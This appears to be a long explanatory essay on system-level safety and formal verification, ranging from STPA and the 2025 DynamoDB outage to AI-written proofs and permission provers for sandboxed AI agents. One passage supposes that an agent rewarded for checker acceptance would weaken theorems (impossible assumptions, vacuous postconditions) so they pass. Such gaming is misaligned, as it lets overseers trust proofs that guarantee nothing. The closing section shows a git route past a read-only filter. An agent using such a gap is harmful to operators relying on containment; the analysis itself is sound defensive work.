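Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of any one component. For example, nobody can tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one valve, because the danger depends on what flows through it and what the rest of the plant does. Making every component more reliable therefore does not necessarily make the system safer.

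Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Software, pilots, managers and regulators are all controllers, and a system is safe if together they keep it within certain constraints. Each controller acts on a model of what it controls and updates the model from feedback. Many accidents happen because a model is wrong. At Warsaw, the computer treated the aircraft as airborne when it was on the runway. The pilots felt the bump of the right landing gear and had the mistaken impression that the left was down too.

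Her method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Applied to the A320's brakes, they would go roughly like this:

1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The loss is deaths or injuries. One hazard is that the aircraft cannot stop on the runway, and another is that it loses lift in flight.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The pilots command the spoilers, and the computer decides whether to extend them. Sensors report on the legs and wheels. The diagram also includes the control tower, which reports the wind, and the airline, which tells pilots how fast to fly.
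3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each action, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Extending the spoilers is dangerous in the air, and failing to extend them is dangerous on the runway.
4. *Find out how each could happen.* The computer might fail to extend the spoilers because a sensor is broken, but also because one leg carries too little weight and the wheels are sliding.

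The third step requires analysts to consider both ways the brakes can go wrong, whereas the A320's conditions guarded mainly against one. But none of the steps can show that the analysts' list is complete, and the list is much easier to fill in after the accident.

Rushby agrees that most kinds of safety emerge from the interactions of many components, but he wants to establish safety by working up from the components. He plans to remove unintended interactions by partitioning and then verify the intended ones. He presents this as a research programme, and in 2011 he considered guarantees derived from components generally infeasible for critical properties.

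Partitioning would not have helped at Warsaw, because the only interaction that mattered was an intended one, in which the sensors correctly reported to the braking computer that one leg was not compressed. Verifying the intended interactions could have helped. If the property is "the spoilers extend within two seconds of touchdown", and the model treats touchdown and compression as separate facts, the tool that Rushby uses to find missing assumptions would soon return a landing on one leg as a counterexample.

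The two approaches are therefore closer than they look. Rushby describes a hazard and an assumption as two sides of the same coin, since the assumption is that the hazard does not occur. But his tool needs a property to check, so someone must think to ask whether the spoilers might fail to extend. STPA's third step is meant to prompt that question.

### How an old plan took down DynamoDB

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Late on 19 October 2025, DNS stopped returning any address for DynamoDB's main name in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

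AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces this to a race, an error that occurs only when concurrent steps happen in a particular order. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans to Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. They run in separate data-centre zones so that one can carry on if another fails. With the made-up plan numbers that Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team used in a talk, which Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, transcribed by machine, the race went as follows:

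1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the active plan. To change a name's records, it needs a lock that only one Enactor can hold. It fails to get the lock several times in a row and waits after each attempt.
2. The Planner meanwhile writes many newer plans. Enactor B applies plan 145 and starts deleting plans that are much older.
3. A finally gets the lock and makes plan 110 active. Its check is now out of date.
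4. B deletes plan 110 because it is much older than plan 145.

This is the same mistake as Alice's cached permission, because the answer was true when the program checked and false when it acted.

The next plan should have repaired the damage within moments, but it could not be applied. An update succeeded only if it both applied the new plan and recorded the old one, so that engineers could return to it. The active plan was gone, so there was nothing to record, and every later update failed. Engineers had to restore the addresses by hand, which took until 2:25 in the morning, more than two and a half hours after the failure.

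Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the incident: the use of several Enactors, the lock, the deletion of old plans, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. Engineers had added each to make the system more reliable or easier to reason about.

### How the failure spread

The DNS failure caused a chain of other failures. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Existing virtual machines kept running, but as leases gradually expired, EC2 could not start new ones on the affected servers. When DynamoDB recovered, EC2 had so many leases to restore that its attempts timed out before they finished, and it kept adding new attempts to the queue.

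A hypothetical example shows why such a system does not recover by itself. Suppose it can process 20 attempts a second, and an attempt times out after 100 seconds. If 10,000 servers need leases at once, the first 2,000 succeed. The other 8,000 time out in the queue, and each submits a new attempt at the back. The system then spends 400 seconds processing expired attempts, by which time the new ones have expired too. If engineers empty the queue and admit 1,000 servers at a time, each group takes 50 seconds, and all 10,000 have leases in less than nine minutes.

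AWS's engineers similarly limited incoming requests and restarted the lease managers, which emptied the queues, and EC2 had all its leases back by 5:28 a.m. But a backlog of network settings had built up, so new virtual machines started without working connections. The load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, tested these machines and sometimes marked healthy ones as failed. They repeatedly took machines out of service and put them back. This overloaded the testing system, which caused even more capacity to go out of service. EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after the DNS repair.

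A smaller failure affected AWS's Support Center. It switched to another region as planned, and it was designed to bypass the account-information system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid answers, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers. Rushby observes that systems with many layers of backup often cope well when a subsystem fails cleanly, but less well when it behaves incorrectly.

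### What a proof would have had to state

To prevent the original failure, a proof would have had to show that the active plan is never deleted. This is a safety property of the Planner, all the Enactors and the records in Route 53 together. An Enactor running alone satisfies it, because it deletes only plans much older than the one it has just made active, but that does not guarantee the property when several Enactors run at once.

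Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, wrote this property as a formula and tested it on a small model based on AWS's public report, with one Planner and two Enactors. The model checker Spin, which explores every order in which a model's steps can occur, found a violation with only four plans. The faster Enactor applied plan 4 and began deleting old plans, the slower one then made plan 3 active, and the faster one deleted plan 3.

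Whether a model reveals the race depends on how finely it divides the work into steps. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a first version that treated receiving a plan, applying it and deleting old ones as a single indivisible step. The race could not occur in that version and appeared only when the three actions were separated. Amazon's isolation proof similarly treats each hypercall as one step, and it has to justify that simplification.

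Rely-guarantee reasoning exposes the error without a search. The deletion step relies on the other Enactors not making an old plan active. The Enactors guarantee only that a plan was newer than the active one when they checked, which is not enough. Younas repairs his model by making the critical steps indivisible, so that nothing can change between the check and the action.

This property would have prevented the failure of the DNS records, but it does not cover recovery. Guaranteeing recovery would also require proving that a new plan eventually takes effect if the active one is lost, and that EC2 can restore leases faster than attempts time out.

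The Enactors interfered with each other through DNS records that they were supposed to share, and no customer's virtual machine read or changed another's memory. Amazon's engine for isolating virtual machines was not yet in service, but the theorems proved about it would not have prevented the failure. None of the proved properties that Saidi lists concerns availability, so all of them can hold for every server in a region while no customer can start a new machine.

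### How Amazon checks interactions

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes several methods that Amazon's engineers use for such problems. One is to check a model of the design before writing the code. The engineers first used Lamport's language TLA+ for this, but many programmers found it hard to learn, so AWS also adopted P, a language in which a design consists of state machines that send each other messages. When Amazon's storage service S3 began to guarantee that every read returns the latest write, its engineers modelled the new protocol in P and found several errors in the design.

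A design model covers the orders in which messages can arrive and machines can fail, which a proof about one component's code usually assumes. But it does not show that the code follows the design. Amazon has two ways to narrow this gap. PObserve compares logs from the running system with the behaviour that the P model allows. Deterministic simulation runs the real code of a distributed system in a single thread, while the test controls every delay and the order of messages. Engineers can then make one Enactor wait while another overtakes it, and repeat the same run after changing the code.

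Engineers also cause failures on purpose. Amazon ran 733 such experiments for its shopping site before its 2024 Prime Day sale. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study in which 92 percent of the catastrophic failures it examined came from mishandling nonfatal errors. The attempt to record a missing plan fits this description well.

Amazon reserves full proofs for critical boundaries, such as access decisions. Cedar, an access policy language, has an implementation in the verification language Dafny with proofs of several security properties. Engineers test the faster production version, written in Rust, by comparing its answers with those of the Dafny version. This gives good evidence that a decision follows from the policies, but the policies may still be out of date.

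None of these methods caught the DNS race. According to Howard, the DynamoDB team had formal models of many other parts of the service but not of this one. The engineers built a TLA+ model after the outage and found that the original design was correct, but the code had gradually diverged from it in small details. A model from the design stage would therefore have passed every check and would not have prevented the outage by itself.

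The outage is therefore also a less clear example than Warsaw of a failure in which every component met its specification. The Enactor's code was wrong by the standard of the original design, although nobody had turned that design into a formal specification. Simulating the real code would have had a better chance of finding the race, but only if someone had written a test for deleting the active plan. Howard points out that an ordinary test might run a million times without producing the order of events that triggers the failure.

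The engineers then had Amazon's AI assistant, Q, compare the model with the production code. Some of the differences it found were deliberate simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. The team validated a fix within two days and deployed it worldwide by 28 October.

The collapse of EC2's leases is harder to catch with any of these tools. Brooker and Desai call such events metastable failures, because the system stays broken after the trigger has gone. They write that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the categories of safety and liveness. Strictly, "every server eventually gets a lease" is a liveness property, but whether it holds depends on speeds, timeouts and queue lengths, which most design models leave out. Amazon increasingly uses simulations that include timing, though Brooker and Desai say the tools are still at an early stage.

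### Three gaps with different remedies

Failures of this kind can come from three different gaps in the argument:

| Gap | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated the system property | the active DNS plan must never be deleted | hazard analysis, such as STPA |
| The property does not follow from the components' specifications | Alice loses access as soon as her permission ends | an attempt to prove it |
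| The property follows only under an assumption that nobody checked | the A320's sensors detect every touchdown promptly | a list of assumptions, and tests of each |

A property that does not follow from the parts is the easiest problem to find if someone attempts the proof, because the proof fails and a model checker can often produce a counterexample, such as Alice's request at 9:00:40. An unchecked assumption is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. *AI is making software harder to secure* (Runtime Verification, 2026) gives a recent example from cryptocurrency, in which KelpDAO lost $292 million after attackers compromised a single outside verifier, which then signed a forged message. The code worked as its developers intended, and the mistake was to assume that the verifier's signature could be trusted. Runtime Verification sells formal verification, but it is right that such assumptions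 are rarely written down.

A missing property is the hardest to find because proof tools don't detect missing theorems. But it is sometimes hard to distinguish from an unchecked assumption. Howard's team had considered that an Enactor might install an older plan and judged this harmless, because a newer one would soon replace it. They had not considered that the plan might be old enough for another Enactor to delete. One can describe this oversight as a property that nobody stated or as an unchecked assumption about delays. Writing down either one would have given an engineer a reason to test what happens when an Enactor falls 35 plans behind.

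## What cheap AI-written proofs change

Until recently, writing such a property took much less work than proving it. The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, and the proofs of the C compiler CompCert are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). AI models can now write large proofs in days or weeks, but more proofs about single components would not have kept Alice out of the payroll file.

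### The price of a proof in 2026

Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used AI to verify the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for cryptocurrency contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. Lean FRO reports that writing the 39,000 lines of Lean took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, repaired broken proofs and worked through the routine cases. Reasoning about function calls still needed human insight and took two days.

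AI can also save much more time than this. In February 2026 the verification company Theorem announced that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved the translation correct. People spent about two days on the project, which Theorem estimates would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand. A textbook is easier than most software, and the manual figure is a guess, but the time saved would be large even if that figure is far too high.

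Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had expected something like this. A proof assistant rejects invalid proofs, and the AI model can then try again, so it does little harm if the model invents nonsense. Kleppmann would rather have an AI model prove its code correct than have people review it.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem applied this to existing software on a large scale. They started from fuzz tests, each of which has a small program, often called a harness, that passes its input to a library. A fuzzer runs the harness on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, does this continuously for open-source projects.

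A fuzz test checks that the harness exits normally on the inputs the fuzzer happens to try. The theorem covers all of them:

- For every input under 64 MB, the compiled harness exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. In a few weeks, Claude proved theorems of this form for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Nobody had to invent a specification for each library, because the harnesses already existed and the rest of each theorem statement is nearly the same.

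Like the Signal proof, these theorems are about machine code, here for RISC-V processors. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

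Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Where Claude changed the code, the theorem applies only to the repaired version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes and the specifications of targets it could not prove.

The model behind the theorems describes a single-threaded, statically linked program on Linux with a fixed amount of memory. A statically linked program's file contains a copy of all the library code it uses. OpenNET lists concurrency, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks.

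### Why the theorem stops at the test program

Suppose a library function *get*(*buf*, *len*, *i*) returns byte *i* of a buffer of *len* bytes without checking that *i* is less than *len*. The harness puts its input in a buffer and, if the buffer is not empty, calls *get* to read byte 0. The harness never crashes, and Claude could prove that. A mail program that uses the same library takes *i* from an incoming message, so an attacker can send a message that makes the program read byte 5,000 of a 100-byte buffer.

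The theorem is true, but it covers only the calls the harness makes, in the order it makes them. Other programs may close a file twice or call the library from two threads at once.

A reusable contract for *get* would be:

- *Precondition:* *buf* points to *len* readable bytes, and 0 ≤ *i* < *len*.
- *Postcondition:* the function returns byte *i* and changes nothing else in memory.

Someone proves this once for the library. After that, the proof for each program that uses the library only has to show that the precondition holds at every call. For the mail program, that proof fails at the call that reads byte 5,000. The harness theorem follows from the contract and a few lines about the harness, but it does not imply the contract.

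Extracting such contracts from the existing proofs may be difficult. A proof about the harness has to establish facts about *get*, but only for *i* = 0. Compilers also often merge a small function into the code that calls it, which leaves no separate function in the machine code for a contract to apply to.

"Exits normally" is also a weak requirement. Unless the harness contains assertions about the results, a library that rejected every input with an error message would meet it. In another Anthropic result, which comes closer to a library contract, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression method conforms to the published standard, RFC 1950. A program that uses this implementation can therefore rely on more than the absence of crashes.

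Contracts would also make proofs easier to maintain. Suppose 50 programs include the library, each with its own whole-program proof. A one-line fix to the library changes the machine code of all 50, so every proof needs repair. With a contract, only the library's proof needs repair, as long as the new version still meets the contract and the other proofs don't depend on where the code sits in memory. AI makes 50 repairs practical, but somebody still has to run them before shipping an urgent security fix.

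### Zellic's proof for x86

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. As Anthropic acknowledges, most use x86 or Arm processors and link dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux, which provides basic services such as memory allocation and input and output. A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof that deals with two of these differences. Leip believes it is the first published proof to cover a complete run of such a program on Linux (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026).

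| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | x86, one specific model |
| C library | musl | glibc |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean |
| Linking | static | static |
| Threads | one | one |
| Property | the harness exits normally on every input under 64 MB | every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way |

Using glibc makes even a tiny program complicated. Before the program's own code starts, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. Start-up includes comparing two strings. Musl's string comparison routine has 14 instructions and 4 branches, while the version glibc selected on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

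The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, though it restricts what the program may have printed by then. It also assumes that the kernel grants every request for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Leip presents the release as a research preview. It came about six weeks after the project began.

The theorem covers only one processor model because glibc selects its string routines to suit the processor, and on another model it may select a routine that the proof does not cover. A contract for string comparison would remove this limit. Engineers could prove that each version of the routine meets the contract and use only the contract in the rest of the proof.

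Neither project covers dynamic linking, where contracts are unavoidable. A dynamically linked program loads its libraries when it starts, in whatever version the machine has installed. The program's file does not contain the library code, so a proof about the program has to assume something about how that code behaves.

### From single functions to whole programs

In 2025 AI models were bad at compositional reasoning. The evidence came from programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write contracts next to the code and an automatic verifier checks the code against them. In DafnyBench, a standard test, a model is given a program with missing hints, such as loop invariants, and must restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the program.

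In *Re:Form* (2025), a model beat much larger commercial ones on DafnyBench after some training. This made the researchers suspicious of the benchmark, so they developed DafnyCOMP, which tests whether models can specify functions that work together. An automatic process assembles programs from several functions and translates them from Python into Dafny, with repeated checking and repair. *Local Success Does Not Compose*, which presents DafnyCOMP, found that models that did well on single functions did far worse on these programs. It attributed the failures to fragile specifications, mismatches between code and proof, and unstable reasoning.

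A specification can be strong enough to verify one function but too weak to verify another that calls it. Suppose *largest* returns the largest number in a list, and its postcondition is that no number in the list exceeds the result. This is true, and the verifier accepts it. Another function calls *largest*, then searches the list for the result and relies on finding it. The verifier checks this caller using only the contract of *largest*, which does not guarantee that the result is in the list. The caller's proof fails until someone adds that guarantee.

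Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2025 scores no longer reflect what they can do. The best DafnyBench score in the original study was about 68 percent. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a later re-evaluation in which the best single model scored about 89 percent and all the models combined scored 96 percent. DafnyBench tests local repairs, though. The October proofs are better evidence about composition because Claude had to reason across all the calls between the many functions in an 18,000-instruction program.

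But the October proofs did not require reusable specifications. Each intermediate fact had to work for only one program, whereas a library contract has to work for callers that have not been written yet. It is therefore still worth testing newer models on specifications, as DafnyCOMP does.

If proofs are cheap enough, engineers may not need library contracts for a program that fits in a single file. They can prove the whole program at once, as both projects did. How far this will scale depends on how fast proofs grow with program length. The proof of the 18,000-instruction program has 33 lines per instruction. The Signal program is nearly eight times as long, and its proof has about 46 lines per instruction. If Lamport's rule that a proof grows with the square of the specification also applied to code, the number of lines per instruction would have grown nearly eightfold.

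The two projects proved different properties in different proof assistants, so this is weak evidence. Still, the growth rate of proofs matters much more for larger software. At 40 lines per instruction, a program with 10 million instructions would need 400 million lines of proof, about twice what Claude has already written. If proof length instead grew with the square of the number of instructions, starting from 600,000 lines for 18,000 instructions, the same program would need about 185 billion lines.

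Even then, the file store and the authorisation service would run in separate virtual machines, so a proof about the two together would need to model both their clocks and the channel between them.

### The bottleneck moves to specifications and models

Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported in September 2026 that Claude had formalised part of Anthropic's code and produced 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome such results but argue that they don't establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they write, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in these areas, but they have good evidence.

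When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the database etcd's implementation of the Raft protocol, Claude produced essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. A model of ZooKeeper, another coordination service, used a set to store the votes that a server receives. If a server changes its vote from A to B, the set contains both votes, while the real code overwrites the first. Such specifications from leading AI models scored nearly 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

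Specifications can also fail to express what people want. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a 2026 benchmark of tools that translate mathematics into Lean. One tool received the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). It declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study, 89.5 percent of an AI agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original mathematics.

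These mistakes look unintentional, but training could make them worse. If developers reward an AI agent whenever the checker accepts its proof, weakening the theorem may be easier than finding a bug. Besides making impossible assumptions, the agent could choose a postcondition that nearly any code satisfies, or a model in which the dangerous state never occurs. Kleppmann's argument doesn't apply here, because the proofs are valid and the checker correctly accepts them.

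Keles gives another reason to expect less scrutiny than before. When a verified compiler took years to build, its developers' reputations depended on proving something worthwhile, and other researchers reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, which is too much for anyone to review that way. Keles also notes that even for proofs about machine code, people still have to check the descriptions of the processor and of Linux.

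A reader may also overestimate how much of a system a sound proof covers. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the core parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. According to *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), the project established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

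### Checking the specification

The simplest remedy is for people to write or review the specifications and leave the proofs to AI. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) wrote most of the specification for a bitset by hand and used AI heavily for the proofs. A bitset stores a set of small numbers as individual bits. Its specification is easy to judge because a bitset should behave like an ordinary set. Inserting 5, for example, should produce a set that contains 5 and everything in the original.

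For larger programs there is much more to read. Leip argues that most of the effort is needed only once, because the same description of the processor serves every program. That is a good argument for "exits normally", which also needs only a short statement for each program. It is weaker for Signal, where the specifications and definitions take up more than twice as many lines as the description of the processor.

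Proof tools can check some properties of a specification. Before proving the claim about 3ˣ, one can try to prove that some natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and the attempt will fail. Trying to prove that a specification allows only one answer for each input would have exposed the weak contract for *largest*. One can also try to prove that a specification has consequences everyone agrees on, as AWS's engineers did for their authorisation engine.

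A proof can also show that code matches a model. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a model of the rules that ensure users of the Monad cryptocurrency network can pay their fees. Modelling exposed a bug in the design within weeks, before anyone had written the code. Later, the engineers proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model.

Sometimes existing code can supply the specification. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a tool reads the original program and generates the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. The same idea suits maintenance, because much of the work on large programs is meant to preserve their behaviour. A faster version of the authorisation engine, for instance, should give the same answers as the old one. But a specification obtained this way also requires the new version to reproduce the old one's bugs.

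Planting bugs in a program tests whether its specification rejects bad code. Suppose someone changes *largest* so that it always returns the highest number the computer can store. No number in the list exceeds that, so the faulty function still meets the weak contract, and the verifier accepts it. The proof fails under the stronger contract. DeepMind tested its Signal specifications in a similar way, and Fonseca and colleagues did so with IronFleet's.

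AI reviewers catch only some faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Verus, in which some specifications accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

Ordinary tests can compare a specification with the real system. As part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how the standard interpreter behaves. The proof cannot show that this description is right, so the researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

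Combining components is a good test of their contracts. If the contract for *largest* has a precondition that no caller can satisfy, or a postcondition too weak for what a caller needs, the caller's proof fails and an engineer sees the failure. Keles notes that CompCert and seL4 earned part of their reputation this way, because other people built verified systems on top of them. No other proof uses a harness theorem, so it never gets this test. The requirement on a whole system doesn't get it either, so people have to judge for themselves whether "access ends within 65 seconds" is what they need.

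## Systems that contain learned models and AI agents

Engineers can repair the contract for *largest* because everyone agrees on what the function should do. For many neural networks, nobody can write such a contract. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024) explain in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that this is because developers train a network on labelled examples, without any formal requirement. A network that finds the centre line in a picture of a runway has no precondition that defines "a picture of a runway", so a component proof has no exact statement to establish.

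Engineers then cannot take the first of the four steps for that component, but they can still work in reverse and ask how badly the network may perform before the rest of the system becomes unsafe.

### A network that guides a taxiing aircraft

The main example is TaxiNet, a network that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A controller uses the estimates to steer the aircraft, and the camera then takes another picture. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. On 11,108 test images, the network's average errors were about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees, according to Păsăreanu's slides *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

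The method removes the camera and the network from the model and lets the estimates be anything at all. What remains is a conventional controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion, which a model checker can handle. To keep the model small, it divides distance and angle into three ranges each. The middle ranges reach about 2.7 metres and 11.7 degrees to either side. If positive values mean "right", the derived assumption treats the nine possible estimates as if the controller responds like this:

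| Estimate | Pointing left | Pointing straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | steer right | steer right | go straight |
| On the line | steer right | go straight | steer left |
| Right of the line | go straight | steer left | steer left |

Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight, but the network reports that it is on the left:

1. The controller steers right. The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right.
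2. If the next estimate makes the controller steer left, the aircraft straightens out and can return to the line.
3. If the next estimate is any of the other six, the aircraft goes on to violate one of the two limits.

The model checker finds all such sequences, and the assumption forbids exactly those. When the aircraft is right of the line and pointing right, the assumption requires the network to give one of the three estimates that lead to "steer left". Two of these estimates are wrong but harmless. This is the weakest assumption that works, like those Rushby calculated for his self-checking pair. The modelled system is safe if and only if the network meets it.

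Someone still has to show that the network meets the assumption. Păsăreanu considers a proof difficult and perhaps impossible, because it would have to cover the whole network and everything the camera might see. The alternative is a monitor that checks the network's estimates while the aircraft is moving and puts the aircraft into a safe state if the estimates violate the assumption. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it uses a version of the assumption that mentions only estimates. This works because the model of the controller and the aircraft links each sequence of estimates to the positions that can follow. On an icy taxiway, where steering has less effect, the aircraft could reach positions that the model rules out.

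The monitor lets the system operate without a proof about the network, but the system then needs a safe state to go to. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but the same monitor would be much less useful during a landing. If the monitor is strict and the network is inaccurate, the aircraft could also stop so often that it never reaches the runway, without violating any safety property.

### Replacing the network with probabilities

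The second version of the method replaces the network with measured error rates. For each true position, the researchers count how often the network reports each possible estimate on the test images. With these rates, the system can be modelled as a chain of random steps, and the tool PRISM computes the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the permitted range. The size of this chain depends on the number of possible estimates, so a network with a billion parameters would be no harder to analyse than a small one.

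The researchers also added a check that searches the network's internal activity for patterns associated with wrong answers. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82 percent) passed. After a set number of failed checks, the system aborts and can hand control to the pilot. With this check, the analysis uses error rates only from images that pass, and the computed risk falls.

Error rates estimated from a sample are uncertain. If 1,000 images of one position produce no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The researchers therefore used another tool, FACT, to compute a confidence interval for the final probability.

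The interval accounts for the limited number of images, but not for an unrepresentative selection of them. If the test set contains only dry runways, the calculation provides no evidence about snowy ones. Păsăreanu puts "representative" in quotation marks for this reason and describes the result as an average-case analysis, which a system should pass at the very least.

Another assumption in the model is that the chance of an error depends only on the aircraft's current position. But successive errors can share a cause. If a skid mark causes one dangerous error and is still in view in the next picture, a second error is much more likely than in the model.

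Rules for combining test scores need the same scrutiny. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes attaching such scores to each model or dataset and calculating a score for the combination. In one example, two models that vote together have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the pair gets the lower score, which Zhao calls conservative. But the first model fails on 20 percent of the attacks and the second on 40 percent. If these are different attacks and the pair succeeds only when both models do, its score is 0.4.

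### When an agent writes the component

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or an email account. It can write a component of a system or serve as one. A component it writes is ordinary code, which can have a specification even though the model has none.

Damera and colleagues give an AI agent the contract quotient as its task. Their software derives the quotient from a model of the system's architecture and can recompute it if a neighbouring component's contract changes.

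The quotient may refer to things the new component cannot observe. In the warehouse example, the robot must stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker, but its controller knows only the reported position, which is slightly wrong and slightly old. Suppose the report can be off by 0.10 metres and is 0.2 seconds old, the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, and the worker walks towards it at 1.5. The reported distance must then be at least:

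- 0.40 + 0.10 + (0.5 + 1.5) × 0.2 = 0.90 metres

An engineer has to replace the quotient with a stricter requirement of this kind, and the software checks that the replacement refines the quotient.

Correctness by construction also requires the delivered code to meet the requirement. Damera and colleagues test the code in simulated episodes and acknowledge that no number of episodes can prove a claim about all possible ones. The tests can only bound the probability of a violation under the sampled conditions. As AI-written proofs become easier to produce, they could provide the missing guarantee for the controller's code, but not for the camera.

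### Proving what an agent is permitted to do

An agent that acts on its own is harder to handle because it may run any command its tools accept. The worst-case method still applies, since it assumes nothing about the agent and proves limits on what it can do. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a system for this, runs each agent in a sandbox, and a supervisor outside the sandbox checks every outgoing request against a policy. A policy prover can establish that the modelled permissions stay within a boundary set by the operator, or give an example of an action that exceeds it.

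OpenShell's *Harden Sandbox Policy* describes an early design for a prover that checks whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write something when the policy is meant to be read-only. The prover needs the policy, a description of what the agent's credentials authorise, and a list of what each program in the sandbox can do. It turns these into logical constraints for Z3, a program that either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that none exist.

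Suppose an agent should be able to read from GitHub, where the company keeps its code, but not change anything. The policy blocks all write requests to GitHub's ordinary web interface. The agent can use curl, a program that sends web requests, and git, which downloads and uploads code. A write is possible if some program meets four conditions:

| Condition | curl | git |
|---|---|---|
| The policy lets it connect to GitHub | yes | yes |
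| It can send a write | yes | yes |
| The write gets past the policy's filter | no | yes |
| The agent's access token authorises the write | yes | yes |

Git uses its own protocol inside the encrypted connection, so the filter's rules for web requests don't apply to it, and Z3 returns git as a counterexample. If the operator removes git or issues a read-only token, no program meets all four conditions, and Z3 reports that no write is possible. The filter and the token each worked as designed, so checking either one alone would have missed the problem.

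The prover's result depends on the list of what programs can do. If the list omits that a Python script can also use git's protocol, the prover may approve a policy that permits writes. An experimental version of the OpenShell prover did not yet model explicit deny rules and several other features, but reported them as unsupported. Operators can also accept known risks. An agent that uses a language model on another company's servers has to send data there, so a "pass" may mean that data can leave only by routes the operator has accepted.

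Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a related tool for rules written in its policy language CEL. The tool can check that a rewritten rule permits exactly the same requests as the original. For example, a rule may allow ports 80 and 443 only in production. If an agent drops the brackets while simplifying the rule, the result can be "port 80 in production, or port 443", which opens port 443 everywhere.

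### When a permitted action does harm

A permission proof covers which actions are possible, but the same action can be routine in one task and harmful in another. In an example from the OpenShell project, an agent requests permission to upload the description of a new software release. The prover reports that granting the request would let curl write to GitHub, and a reviewer approves it because it fits the task. The developers deliberately leave out a severity rating because the prover has no information about the task.

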